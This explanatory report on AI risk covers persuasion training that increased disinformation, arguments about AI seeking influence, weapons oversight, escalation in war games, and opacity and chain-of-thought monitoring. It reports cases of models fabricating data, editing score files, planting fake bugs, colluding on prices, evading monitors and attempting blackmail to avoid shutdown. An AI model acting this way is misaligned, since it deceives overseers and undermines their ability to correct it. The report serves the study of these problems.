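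Some of these critics have a commercial interest. One of Rothschild's co-authors and two of the researchers whose study found no infiltration work for Prolific, which supplies survey participants. The critics make a convincing case about how often AI respondents appeared in the surveys they examined, but researchers can count only the fakes they recognise, and Westwood's agent passed nearly every check. Polls that invite people at randomly chosen addresses are harder to infiltrate than panels that anyone can join.

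A polling firm could also create the problem itself by rewarding an AI agent for each completed interview, because the agent could raise its score by inventing interviews. This would be reward hacking. One of the automated research systems described earlier did replace real data with examples it had made up, but the idea that an agent would do this in election polls remains a conjecture.

### Training a model to win approval

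A system may also learn to mislead people because they prefer what it tells them. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested this with two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. In the election experiment, a model read a real candidate's biography and wrote two campaign statements. Twenty simulated voters, each played by GPT-4o-mini with a different personality, chose the one they preferred, and El and Zou trained the model on the winning statement. A second training method also taught the model to predict the voters' comments. The sales experiment worked the same way, with product descriptions and simulated customers.

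The models were instructed to remain truthful, but the training did not check whether they did. If a false detail made a statement more popular, the training reinforced the behaviour that had produced it. The chatbots that Hackenburg and colleagues optimised for persuasion became less accurate in conversations with real people for a similar reason.

Afterwards, El and Zou had each trained model compete against its original version, so that 50% would be a tie. GPT-4o compared the messages with the source material to find false claims:

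| Model and training | Sales won | Pitches with false claims, before and after | Votes won | Statements with disinformation, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, winning messages | 50.1% | 0.9%, 1.4% | 52.4% | 5.7%, 7.0% |
| Qwen, with comments | 50.5% | 0.9%, 1.3% | 53.0% | 5.7%, 7.2% |
| Llama, winning messages | 56.3% | 2.3%, 2.4% | 54.2% | 5.1%, 6.4% |
| Llama, with comments | 55.9% | 2.3%, 2.6% | 54.9% | 5.1%, 6.4% |

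The paper's summary makes the trade-off look larger and neater than it was. It pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, but the first figure comes from Llama and the second from Qwen, under a different training method. It also pairs a 6.3% rise in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, which come from two different training runs of Llama. In absolute terms, the election training led to between one and two more statements with disinformation per hundred.

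The link between winning and lying is also weaker than the paper's title suggests. Qwen's false sales claims rose by more than half in one run, although it won almost no extra sales. In a third experiment, on social media posts, Qwen's disinformation nearly tripled under one method while Llama's fell. More of the campaign statements attacked opponents in populist terms, such as "the radical progressive left's assault on our constitution", but a candidate may sincerely believe such claims.

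El and Zou checked one result with people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitch in 56% of 925 comparisons. They did no similar test with voters. Both election messages promoted the same candidate, so a "vote" in this experiment was a choice between two statements rather than two parties.

A model trained on clients' ratings of its investment reports might learn to exaggerate. If the same model later summarised a party's tax plans, it might exaggerate there too, but whether such habits spread is an open question. El and Zou cite work by Jan Betley and colleagues, who found that training a model on a narrow set of unsafe examples can make it behave badly on unrelated tasks. But El and Zou did not test whether a model trained to sell products became less truthful about politics.

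### Influence as a means to almost any goal

The most general argument comes from *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), in which the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as resources and protection from shutdown. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), calling these things instrumental values because they are useful whatever the final goal is. Influence over people and institutions seems to be one of them. A program that manages a fund and one that searches for a cancer drug could both benefit from more money, computing power and friendlier regulators.

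Influence keeps more outcomes within reach, much as a road that leads to three towns offers more destinations than a road that leads to one. If a traveller's favourite is equally likely to be any of the four towns, the road to three is the right choice three times out of four.

A trading agent might expect to earn its fund $100 million over the next decade, unless a candidate with a 40% chance of winning takes office and bans automated trading. Lowering that chance to 39% would be worth $1 million to the fund on average. To act on this, the agent would need a goal that extends beyond the election, an understanding of how the result would affect that goal, and a way to reach voters. It would act only if no stronger rule or goal stopped it.

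Many existing systems give too little weight to the distant future to have a reason to influence an election. With a discount factor of 0.9, a Q-learning program values $1 million earned 100 steps later at about $27 today. If it makes one decision per minute, anything that happens two hours from now barely affects its choices. Its designer could give the future more weight, but the program learns by trial and error, and elections are too rare for it to learn that campaigning increases its reward. A language-model agent is a more plausible candidate because it can infer from what it has read how an election would affect its goal.

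The argument also shows only that influence would be useful, not that a system would seek it. If there were a 2% chance that people would discover the campaign in the example and close the fund, the expected loss would be about $1.2 million, more than the $1 million gain. Companies face similar choices, and in 2003 the political scientists Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder pointed out how little American firms gave to political campaigns compared with the value of the government decisions at stake. Even organisations that pursue profit, plan years ahead and employ lobbyists often find better uses for their money.

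Another objection is that Omohundro and Bostrom reason about agents that pursue a fixed goal as effectively as possible, and today's language models may be nothing like that. Their developers train them to follow instructions and refuse some requests, and a model may simply finish its task and stop. Defenders of the argument can reply that an owner who tells an agent to maximise a fund's value over ten years has given it a long-term goal. GPT-4's insider trading in Apollo Research's test is also evidence that a model may cheat for profit, but planning a political campaign to protect future profits requires a much longer chain of reasoning.

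No deployed AI system is publicly known to have tried, on its own initiative, to influence an election as a way to further a financial or scientific goal. In the known cases of AI in election campaigns, people used it to pursue a political result. The lack of cases is mildly reassuring at best, because very few firms in the Bank of England's survey had given agents broad autonomy, and a system would also need money, long-term goals and freedom to communicate for the argument to apply.

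## Weapons that people may not understand

The 2014 article's warning about weapons beyond human understanding could mean several things. Perhaps nobody would know the principle by which the weapon works. Or a model might design a weapon that relies on familiar physics or chemistry but be unable to explain why that design beat the alternatives. Or people might understand the design but be unable to follow what the weapon does in use, because it acts too fast or uses too much information.

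The first two cases have parallels in peaceful technology. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, but scientists still debate how they cause unconsciousness. In 2006 NASA launched small satellites with an antenna shaped like a bent paper clip. A program had found the shape by changing earlier designs at random and keeping the ones that performed best. The antenna obeyed ordinary physics and engineers could measure how well it worked, but no engineer had chosen the bends or had a reason for each of them.

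An attacker could likewise use a weapon without understanding it. Doctors would have a harder task, because they would need to know what the weapon had done to the victims in order to treat them.

### What developers report about novel weapons

No public assessment describes an AI-designed weapon that nobody can understand. The closest evidence comes from AI companies' tests of whether their models could help people make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model has "CB-1" capabilities if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use known weapons that could do catastrophic damage. It has "CB-2" capabilities if a well-funded team could use it to develop a novel weapon without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need.

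Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, treats the model as having reached the threshold for known weapons (CB-1) but not the one for novel weapons. The CB-1 judgement is partly a precaution. In the system card for a slightly older model, Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic explained that it is hard to be sure whether a model has passed this threshold, so the company assumes that it has and adds safeguards.

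The second half rests largely on results from the older model, Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from it in these tests and still had several of the weaknesses that had ruled out CB-2. Mythos 5.1 rarely had original ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that took considerable expertise to notice. Experts who worked with it on imagined attacks rated its help on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 is the level of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that it saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. None of the experts has yet given any model a 4.

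Some of the model's figures were guesses. People who knew enough to challenge its advice tended to catch such errors, while others carried them forward. For now, a team that doesn't understand a model's plan can't easily tell whether it would work, which gives some protection against weapons that nobody understands.

Other results were less reassuring. Anthropic had five teams use the model to plan the defence of a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of general biologists from those of plant disease specialists, and the best generalist team outscored one of the two specialist teams on every measure. In a short computer test, the model also designed biological sequences to score well on an unidentified laboratory measurement, without being told what the sequences were for. Anthropic concluded that the model matched top American specialists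 at this task. It regards the skill as necessary for developing novel weapons but far from sufficient.

Anthropic sells the model, and it also wrote the thresholds and decided whether the model had reached them. It ran most of the tests of Mythos 5.1 itself. Outside evaluators, including Frontier Design and METR, did test Opus 5.5 before its release, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). MCNAIR, an outside reviewer of Anthropic's judgement on Mythos 5.1, asked for third-party evaluations and an independent risk assessment.

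Anthropic also changed the wording of the novel-weapons threshold this year. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that the threshold used to refer to helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" and now requires that the model could replace world-leading expertise. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new wording looks harder to meet, since a model could help a competent team a great deal without replacing the best specialist in the world. The company applied its expanded biological safeguards to Opus 5.5 anyway, so the exact verdict matters less. But in June it had already described the same judgement about Mythos 5 as much less clear than for earlier models, so a finding that a model has not reached the threshold probably doesn't mean the model is far below it.

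Even a model that reached the threshold might design a weapon that any specialist could understand. The tests measure whether AI can replace rare expertise, and nobody has published a comparable test of whether experts can understand what it designs.

### The Patriot missile cases of 2003

Soldiers have already lost control of a weapon that its engineers understood. The Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks objects by radar and fires missiles at those it classifies as threats. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its task was to stop ballistic missiles, and it could also defend itself against missiles that home in on radar.

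On 22 March a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both airmen. The aircraft's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had failed, and the Patriot system misidentified it. The crew had about 60 seconds to decide whether it was a friendly bomber or an Iraqi missile, according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004). *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and fired in "perceived self-defense".

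SpaceNews reported that two days later, a Patriot battery locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired at it. The following week, a Patriot shot down a US Navy fighter, killing its pilot.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, nevertheless judged the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriots had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of the missiles did any damage. The operating procedure was largely automatic, and the army had trained operators to trust the software. The board thought such a design would suit heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq the nine missiles arrived among some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft.

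With so many friendly aircraft, even a very accurate classifier can give mostly false alarms. If it recognised every real missile and mistook only one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile, it would raise 9 correct alarms and 41 false ones. An operator who trusted every alarm would be wrong 82% of the time. At an error rate of one in 10,000, there would be about 4 false alarms, and nearly a third of all alarms would still be wrong.

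An operator can correct such errors only with independent information, and the crews had little. The identification system had performed poorly in many training exercises before the war. Links to other radars were weak or missing, and the board wrote that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon weapons testing, asked in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* why the Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all when the coalition controlled the skies. But the crews believed they were shooting at missiles. Coyle's remedy, stricter rules on when to fire, would have helped only if the crews had also had a way to check what the target was.

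Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who led the US Army's work on keeping Patriot operators alert after these deaths, blamed a mix of human and machine failures. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which meant changing the software, displays and training. A person had been present throughout but could not supervise the system effectively, because they had a minute to decide and only the system's own classification to go on.

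### Language models in simulated crises

A language model that advises a government in a crisis would raise a similar problem on a larger scale, because leaders would have to judge its advice quickly. Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) cites James Johnson's argument that AI could weaken nuclear deterrence by shortening the time for decisions and obscuring the reasoning behind them. Deterrence depends on each side reading the other's signals correctly. Payne also cites survey experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz in which nuclear threats backed by automated systems could be more credible because people had less control. A government might therefore give up some control on purpose to make its threats more convincing.

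In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested how language models behave by simulating two weeks of relations among eight fictional nations. In each run, the same model played all eight. Every simulated day, each nation chose from a list of actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. The researchers scored the actions by severity. All five models escalated at times, often suddenly and in ways that were hard to predict. With several models, the nations built up arms in response to one another, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. The most extreme model was a version of GPT-4 that no government would sensibly use as an adviser, because it lacked the later training that makes a model follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

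Those models are now several generations old. Payne tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which are newer. In each of 21 games, two models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. They announced their intentions publicly and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. All-out attacks on the other country were rare. The models misled each other about their intentions without being told to, and threats provoked escalation more often than they produced concessions. No model gave in, although some reduced the level of violence.

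These results are weak evidence of how often a real crisis would turn nuclear. Payne built the scenarios around a nuclear confrontation, and the models may have treated them as a game, since nobody would die. Twenty-one games is also a small sample. Neither study had human players in the same simulation, so neither can show that people would have been more cautious. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts in a war game about a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts, but they could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario affected them strongly.

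The models' behaviour also depends on how people set them up. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) made two simple changes to an earlier study's war game, neither requiring technical skill, and the models escalated much less. The paper concludes that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. A sceptic could answer that if escalation depends so much on the set-up, the models are hard to trust in a crisis nobody has rehearsed.

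### Controlling how a weapon is used

Controlling a weapon's use is different from being able to explain why the weapon works. A commander must be able to predict and limit its effects, and stop it when circumstances change. An anaesthetist has similar control over a drug by adjusting the dose and watching the patient, even without a complete theory of how the drug works. Engineers could explain the Patriot system, but its crews still could not judge a particular target in time.

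An operator can understand exactly how an autonomous weapon works and still not know what it will hit. Once activated, the weapon uses its own sensors to select and attack targets that match a description. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the operator may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where. Yet international humanitarian law requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm to civilians. Someone who knows how the sensor works but not who is near the target cannot make that judgement. Treaties of 1972 and 1993 ban biological and chemical weapons whether or not anyone understands them, so the question of control hardly arises there.

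In the United States, Defense Department Directive 3000.09, last reissued in January 2023, sets the policy on autonomous weapons. It does not ban them, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve many new systems before development and again before use, with exceptions that include supervised systems for defending bases against sudden attack. The directive also requires controls that trained operators can readily understand, which is a much easier standard to meet than understanding everything inside the system.

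AP reported in *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that President Donald Trump ordered an update to this policy on 5 June 2026 to take account of AI's rapid progress. No news reports of a new version had appeared by early December, so the 2023 text still appears to be in force. In July, Tan argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) for updating the policy's definitions, because people still disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon.

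The Pentagon's guidance on choosing targets has moved towards more autonomy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that a version approved in April envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. These statements can both be true, because the guidance describes the future and the official described current practice. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, has since proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and an internal memo has set near-term deadlines for it (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

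No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026, a Geneva conference on the UN-backed convention restricting certain conventional weapons gave government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the mandate says "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reported that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a treaty.

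The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome. It wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and restrictions on the rest. Under that rule, a weapon whose design nobody could explain might still be legal if tests showed that its effects were predictable. But tests cover only the conditions that someone thought to try. The Patriot's designers, for example, had prepared for large numbers of enemy missiles, but the system was used in different conditions.

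## Why people often cannot tell what a system is doing

The Patriot crews had to act on a classification they could not check, and readers of AI-written papers could not tell that an agent had swapped its data. Both faced opacity, which means that people cannot tell why a system acts as it does or what it will do next. Opacity has several sources, and a remedy for one may not address the others.

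### Four sources of opacity

Jenna Burrell, then at the University of California, Berkeley, described three reasons in *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016). Companies and governments keep systems secret, to protect their business or to stop people from gaming the rules. Most people also lack the technical skill to read code. And the scale and form of learned models mean that even experts with full access cannot understand them. Qwen3-8B, the small Alibaba model that ran some of the simulated traders described earlier, is not secret, because anyone can download it. But it consists of about 8 billion numbers, and reading them at one per second would take more than 250 years. Even then, the reader would not understand the model, because a single number rarely stands for anything a person would recognise, such as a price.

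Markets add a fourth source, which is behaviour that exists only when several systems interact. It can arise even with programs that are tiny and completely readable. Suppose two shops each use a Q-learning program that has finished learning. Each program receives its rival's last price and charges either a high or a low price, and both have the same table:

| Rival's last price | Value of charging high | Value of charging low |
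|---|---|---|
| High | 10 | 9 |
| Low | 5 | 6 |

The program picks the larger number in the row, so it copies its rival's last price. The table does not show what customers will pay. If both programs start at the same price, high or low, they stay there forever. If one starts high and the other low, they swap prices every round. If one shop instead uses a program that sets the opposite of its rival's last price, the pair cycles through all four combinations of prices.

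Someone with both tables and the starting prices could work this out by hand. But each shop has only its own table, and programs that are still learning keep changing the conditions for each other. Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025), in *The Agentic Regulator*, argue that banks' usual checks on their models fail for this reason. Banks commonly validate a model once, before using it, and assume that the model and its data will stay much the same. Byrd has good reason to doubt that assumption, because his own trading program learned to spoof. But the paper draws on the theory of complex systems and does not measure how often such checks miss something.

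### Ranking the inputs

Many firms explain a model's decision by ranking its inputs in order of importance. One common method uses Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s to divide a group's winnings among its members. Suppose a trading model would buy 100 shares with no particular information, 300 given only the tilt of the order book, 200 given only the day's news, and 600 given both. Adding the tilt first raises the purchase by 200 shares, and adding it after the news raises it by 400, so the tilt's Shapley value is the average, 300. The same calculation gives the news 200, and the two values add up to the 500 extra shares.

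The method needs only a model's inputs and outputs, so it works on almost any model. For each decision, it gives every input a score. But an honest trader who follows real demand and a spoofer who fakes demand and then sells into it both respond to the imbalance between buy and sell orders, so the method could rank the inputs identically for both. Spoofing also involves a sequence of orders, but each ranking explains only one decision.

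A dishonest owner can also defeat such methods. Most of them test a model on many artificial cases, which often look different from real ones. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues built a model that discriminated by race on real cases but relied on a harmless feature whenever a case looked artificial. The explanations then mostly pointed to the harmless feature. Kurshan and colleagues say that the growing complexity of generative AI makes the traditional methods less effective even when nobody is trying to fool them.

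### Reading the chain of thought

Unlike older trading programs, many language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. A monitor, often another language model, can read this chain of thought for signs of wrongdoing. This works only if the text includes what drives the model's behaviour.

In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning shows what influenced their answers. They added hints about the answer to questions. If a model then switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch. The models often left the hint out of their reasoning, with mention rates below 20%. Lee and Park (2026) cite this finding in *Faithful yet Collusive* as a reason to doubt monitoring. But following a hint takes very little thought, and a model that has to plan a fraud over many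 steps may need to write some of them down.

Lee and Park looked at a longer task. They had nine language models set prices for 300 rounds, each against one or two copies of itself, and asked them to reason step by step. For the two-seller markets, another model listed every claim of cause and effect in the reasoning, for example that a rival's price affected sales. The researchers then used the record of prices, sales and profits to find which of these things actually helped to predict which others. They scored the match between the two lists from 0 to 1. These are the results for five of the models with two sellers:

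| Model | Profit (0 = competition, 1 = full cartel) | Match between stated and actual causes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −2.20 | 0.67 |

A monitor that flagged models for describing the causes of their behaviour inaccurately would have passed GPT-5, which gave the most accurate descriptions but kept profits well above the competitive level. It would have flagged Sonnet 4.5 and Llama about equally, although Sonnet 4.5 earned extra profits and copies of Llama were in a ruinous price war with each other. With three sellers, the extra profits of Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Haiku 4.5 shrank but did not disappear.

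Lee and Park go too far when they claim in their subtitle that monitoring the chain of thought "cannot detect collusion". Sonnet 4.5 wrote openly about cooperating and then priced accordingly, and they accept that a regulator could have spotted this from the reasoning alone. Their results count against the narrower idea that a regulator can catch a colluding model by looking for a mismatch between its words and its actions. They also measured intentions crudely, by looking for certain words and by checking whether each price was above or below the rival's previous one. By that rule, two sellers that both held the cartel price would count as neutral. And they call high profits collusion without testing whether anyone would punish a price cut. Written threats can also cause false alarms, since most of the models that wrote about price wars in Tran and Yu's experiments never started one.

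The reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. A mid-2025 paper co-written by several OpenAI researchers called the chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents, according to Gizmodo. The model card for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, as quoted in The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"*. Monitorability here means how far the reasoning contains the information a monitor would need to catch misbehaviour.

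OpenAI concluded that models like Astra could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, based largely on tests in which it had told the model to do so. It found no sign that Astra hid one line of reasoning inside ordinary-looking text about something else, and it suggested that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That fits the idea that complicated plans are hard to carry out without writing anything down. OpenAI also found Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. This is good news if the tests caught most violations, but METR had already warned, when discussing GPT-5.6 Sol, that a later model with a cleaner record might only be better at evasion.

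A model's design can make its reasoning harder to read. Astra uses looped transformers, which pass the model's internal state through the same layers several times before it writes its next word. This lets it do more work without writing. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the effect on Astra alarmed them less than the precedent. They feared that other companies would take the technique further, until people could not read any of a model's reasoning.

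### Reading a model's internal state

If a model does part of its reasoning without writing it out, researchers can try to find that reasoning in the numbers the model computes along the way. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a tool for this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They mainly studied Anthropic's own Claude models.

A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers and revises the list in a series of layers. For each layer, the researchers calculated how a small change in those numbers would affect the words the model was likely to produce, either immediately or later. They averaged this over 1,000 texts to separate a general readiness to use a word from its role in one particular sentence. Leaving out some rescaling, the calculation is:

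word scores = W × J × h

Here h is the list of numbers at one point in the text, and J converts it into its average effect on the last layer. The model's own W then turns the last layer into a score for every word. The result is a ranked list of words the model is inclined to use, whether or not it ever does. The researchers call the tool the Jacobian lens because a table like J is called a Jacobian.

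Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives an example in which a concept on the list affected the model's answer. The researchers asked the model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spider" appeared in the list before the model answered "8", though the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered "6".

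In a test of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Anthropic asked the model to improve a system's performance score, and the model edited the score file instead of improving the system. While it typed the false figures, "manipulation" rose to the top of the lens's list. In another test, the model failed to find a bug in some software and decided to plant a fake one. The word "fake" appeared in the lens's output before the model had written any word to do with deception.

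A list of words does not show how the words relate. A trading agent that plans to spoof and one that is checking whether its orders might look like spoofing could both have "spoofing" near the top of their lists. The lens also shows only concepts that are single entries in the model's vocabulary, so an idea that needs a phrase may appear in pieces or not at all.

More importantly, much of what a model does does not appear in the list. Anthropic estimates that the patterns the lens reads make up less than a tenth of a model's internal activity. In one experiment, the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" inside a model that was reading a Spanish text. The model answered French when asked to name the language, but still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the text. Models are so practised at continuing text that they seem not to use these patterns for it. Gurnee and colleagues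 warn that the same might be true of well-practised misbehaviour, so they do not claim that the lens is sufficient for monitoring. It might miss spoofing by a trading agent that had been rewarded for it a million times.

Neel Nanda, who leads research on the inner workings of language models at Google DeepMind, reproduced the main findings on an open Alibaba model. In Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), he predicts that the lens will be useful mainly for suggesting what to investigate. He expects it to miss important things and raise many false alarms. The lens also requires access to a model's internal numbers, which a regulator or rival firm usually doesn't have, and it doesn't work on a Q-table, which contains no words.

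### Whether trust requires understanding

People sometimes conclude that nobody should trust a system they cannot understand. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people should use models simple enough to understand for high-stakes decisions, instead of trying to explain opaque ones. She said the simple models often perform just as well. But the philosopher Alex John London argued the same year that medicine has long relied on treatments nobody could explain, because trials had shown that they worked.

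Human traders and scientists are opaque too. In their commentary, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache point out that people often make up explanations of their own thinking. In one experiment, people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenter secretly handed them the other photograph. Many did not notice the switch and explained why they had chosen the face they were now holding. Dehaene and Naccache see a parallel in language models, because earlier work at Anthropic found that a model's account of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it actually added them. Firms employ traders anyway because they can check the traders' results, limit what they may do and dismiss them.

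So trust can't always require understanding how something works. But London's comparison with drugs works because a drug has the same effect after the trial as during it, and a trial can include enough patients to reveal common harms. Tests of AI systems often fall short in both respects, because a system can behave differently once it is in use and the tests can include too few cases to reveal common harms.

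Rare behaviour is hard to test for. If a firm tests a trading program for 1,000 simulated days, a program that manipulates prices on one day in 334 still has a 5% chance of showing no manipulation. There are about 250 trading days in a year, so a clean result can't rule out manipulation about once every 16 months at the 95% confidence level scientists commonly use. The calculation also assumes that the simulated days resemble real ones. The two pricing programs above behaved differently when only their starting prices changed, and a firm that tests its program against current rivals learns little about how it will behave against future ones.

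A language model may also recognise that it is being tested. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant and discovers that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs, but in 71% of them it wrote that the situation was a test. Gurnee and colleagues then suppressed the model's internal patterns for words such as "fake" and "fictional". After this change, it mentioned a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. It did not attempt blackmail in the other 167, often on ethical grounds, so its good behaviour did not depend only on recognising the test. Because the researchers had altered the model, this result does not estimate how often it would attempt blackmail in a real office. But a supervisor who had seen only the original runs would have had no reason to expect any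 blackmail. Goldstein's argument that AI agents cannot tell an experiment from a real market may hold for Q-learning programs, but it seems unreliable for language models.

People also behave better when they know someone is watching. But unlike a bank's traders, thousands of AI agents may be copies of one model, so a test that misses a fault in one copy misses it in all of them.

### Which opacity hides manipulation

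An investigator can recognise most spoofing without understanding the program behind it, because the evidence is the bids, sales and cancellations. Secrecy is the bigger obstacle at this stage. One trader's orders may be spread over several exchanges, and the firm keeps the program's instructions and training records private. The AI auditor in the experiment on automated research did little better than chance until it could read the logs and code.

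A model's size and form matter more once someone has found the manipulation. The firm then has to work out whether training taught the program to spoof, and whether retraining has removed the behavior or only made it harder to detect. Byrd faced this problem when his corrected programs stopped triggering the detector but still made suspiciously large profits. A language model's reasoning and internal patterns could provide clues, even if they are too unreliable to prove that it isn't spoofing. A firm that bought its model from a supplier may not have the skill or access to look for them.

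Secrecy also makes slanted election answers hard to detect. A single answer can be accurate and polite, with the slant visible only when someone compares thousands of answers. The company that runs the chatbot can do this with its own logs, but outsiders have to send in their own questions and hope that voters get similar answers.

Tacit collusion is harder to detect, because even reading every file might not reveal it. Each firm's records could show a sensible program that watches prices and responds to them. But if neither program had ever cut its price, the records would not show how the other would react to a cut. A regulator could use Tran and Yu's forced-cheating test to find out, but it would need working copies of both firms' programs, and neither firm could provide the other's.

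## How human control weakens after decisions are delegated

To prevent harm, someone who understands what a system is doing must also intervene in time. That gets harder as people hand over more decisions, for five main reasons. The decisions may come too fast, or there may be too many to review. Reviewers may defer to the machine, and the people who could take over may lose their skills. Stopping the system may also cost more than its owner is willing to pay.

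### Too fast and too many

During the Flash Crash, the E-mini kept falling until an automatic five-second pause in trading stopped it. A program that sends 100 orders a second will send another 1,000 in the ten seconds a person might need to notice a problem and press a button. The program's supervisor can set limits beforehand and study the records afterwards, but can do little while it is running.

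Slower systems can still make more decisions than people can check. Suppose an insurer's program settles 10,000 claims a day and a person needs two minutes to check each one. Checking them all takes about 333 hours, so the insurer needs 42 reviewers who each work eight hours without a break. If it employs only ten, each has about 29 seconds per claim.

The insurer could check a random 5% of claims instead, which takes about two reviewers. If the program wrongly refuses 100 claims a day, the sample will almost certainly include at least one of them. If it wrongly refuses ten, the chance on any given day is only 40%. Sampling therefore catches common faults but often misses rare ones, and reviewers still have to recognise the mistakes in the sample.

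In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, accepted that people cannot continuously monitor every decision as AI agents become more common, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. One bank in the board's report monitors more than 80 million signals a day for fraud. Checking each one by hand for two minutes would take more than 330,000 people. Staff instead approve each new detection rule that an agent proposes, and the bank's fraud losses fell by over 20% in a year.

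For agents in general, the board recommends that people set the limits on what agents may do, and it wants a person to approve large payments. It expects other AI systems to increasingly watch the agents and alert people to problems. Automated monitoring saves a great deal of work, but people then depend on a second system that may have the same blind spots as the first.

### When reviewers defer to the machine

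Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested for it in 46 doctors who worked in dermatology, in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Each doctor answered questions alone, then could revise their answers after seeing an AI system's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The AI's advice led them to correct 110 wrong answers and abandon 23 right ones.

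When the doctor was right and the AI was wrong, doctors who thought that none of the sources supported the AI's answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. Doctors who thought at least one source supported it kept their own in only 8 of 23. But the doctors judged the sources themselves, and those already persuaded by the AI's answer may have read them more generously, so the experiment can't show how much of this difference the citations caused.

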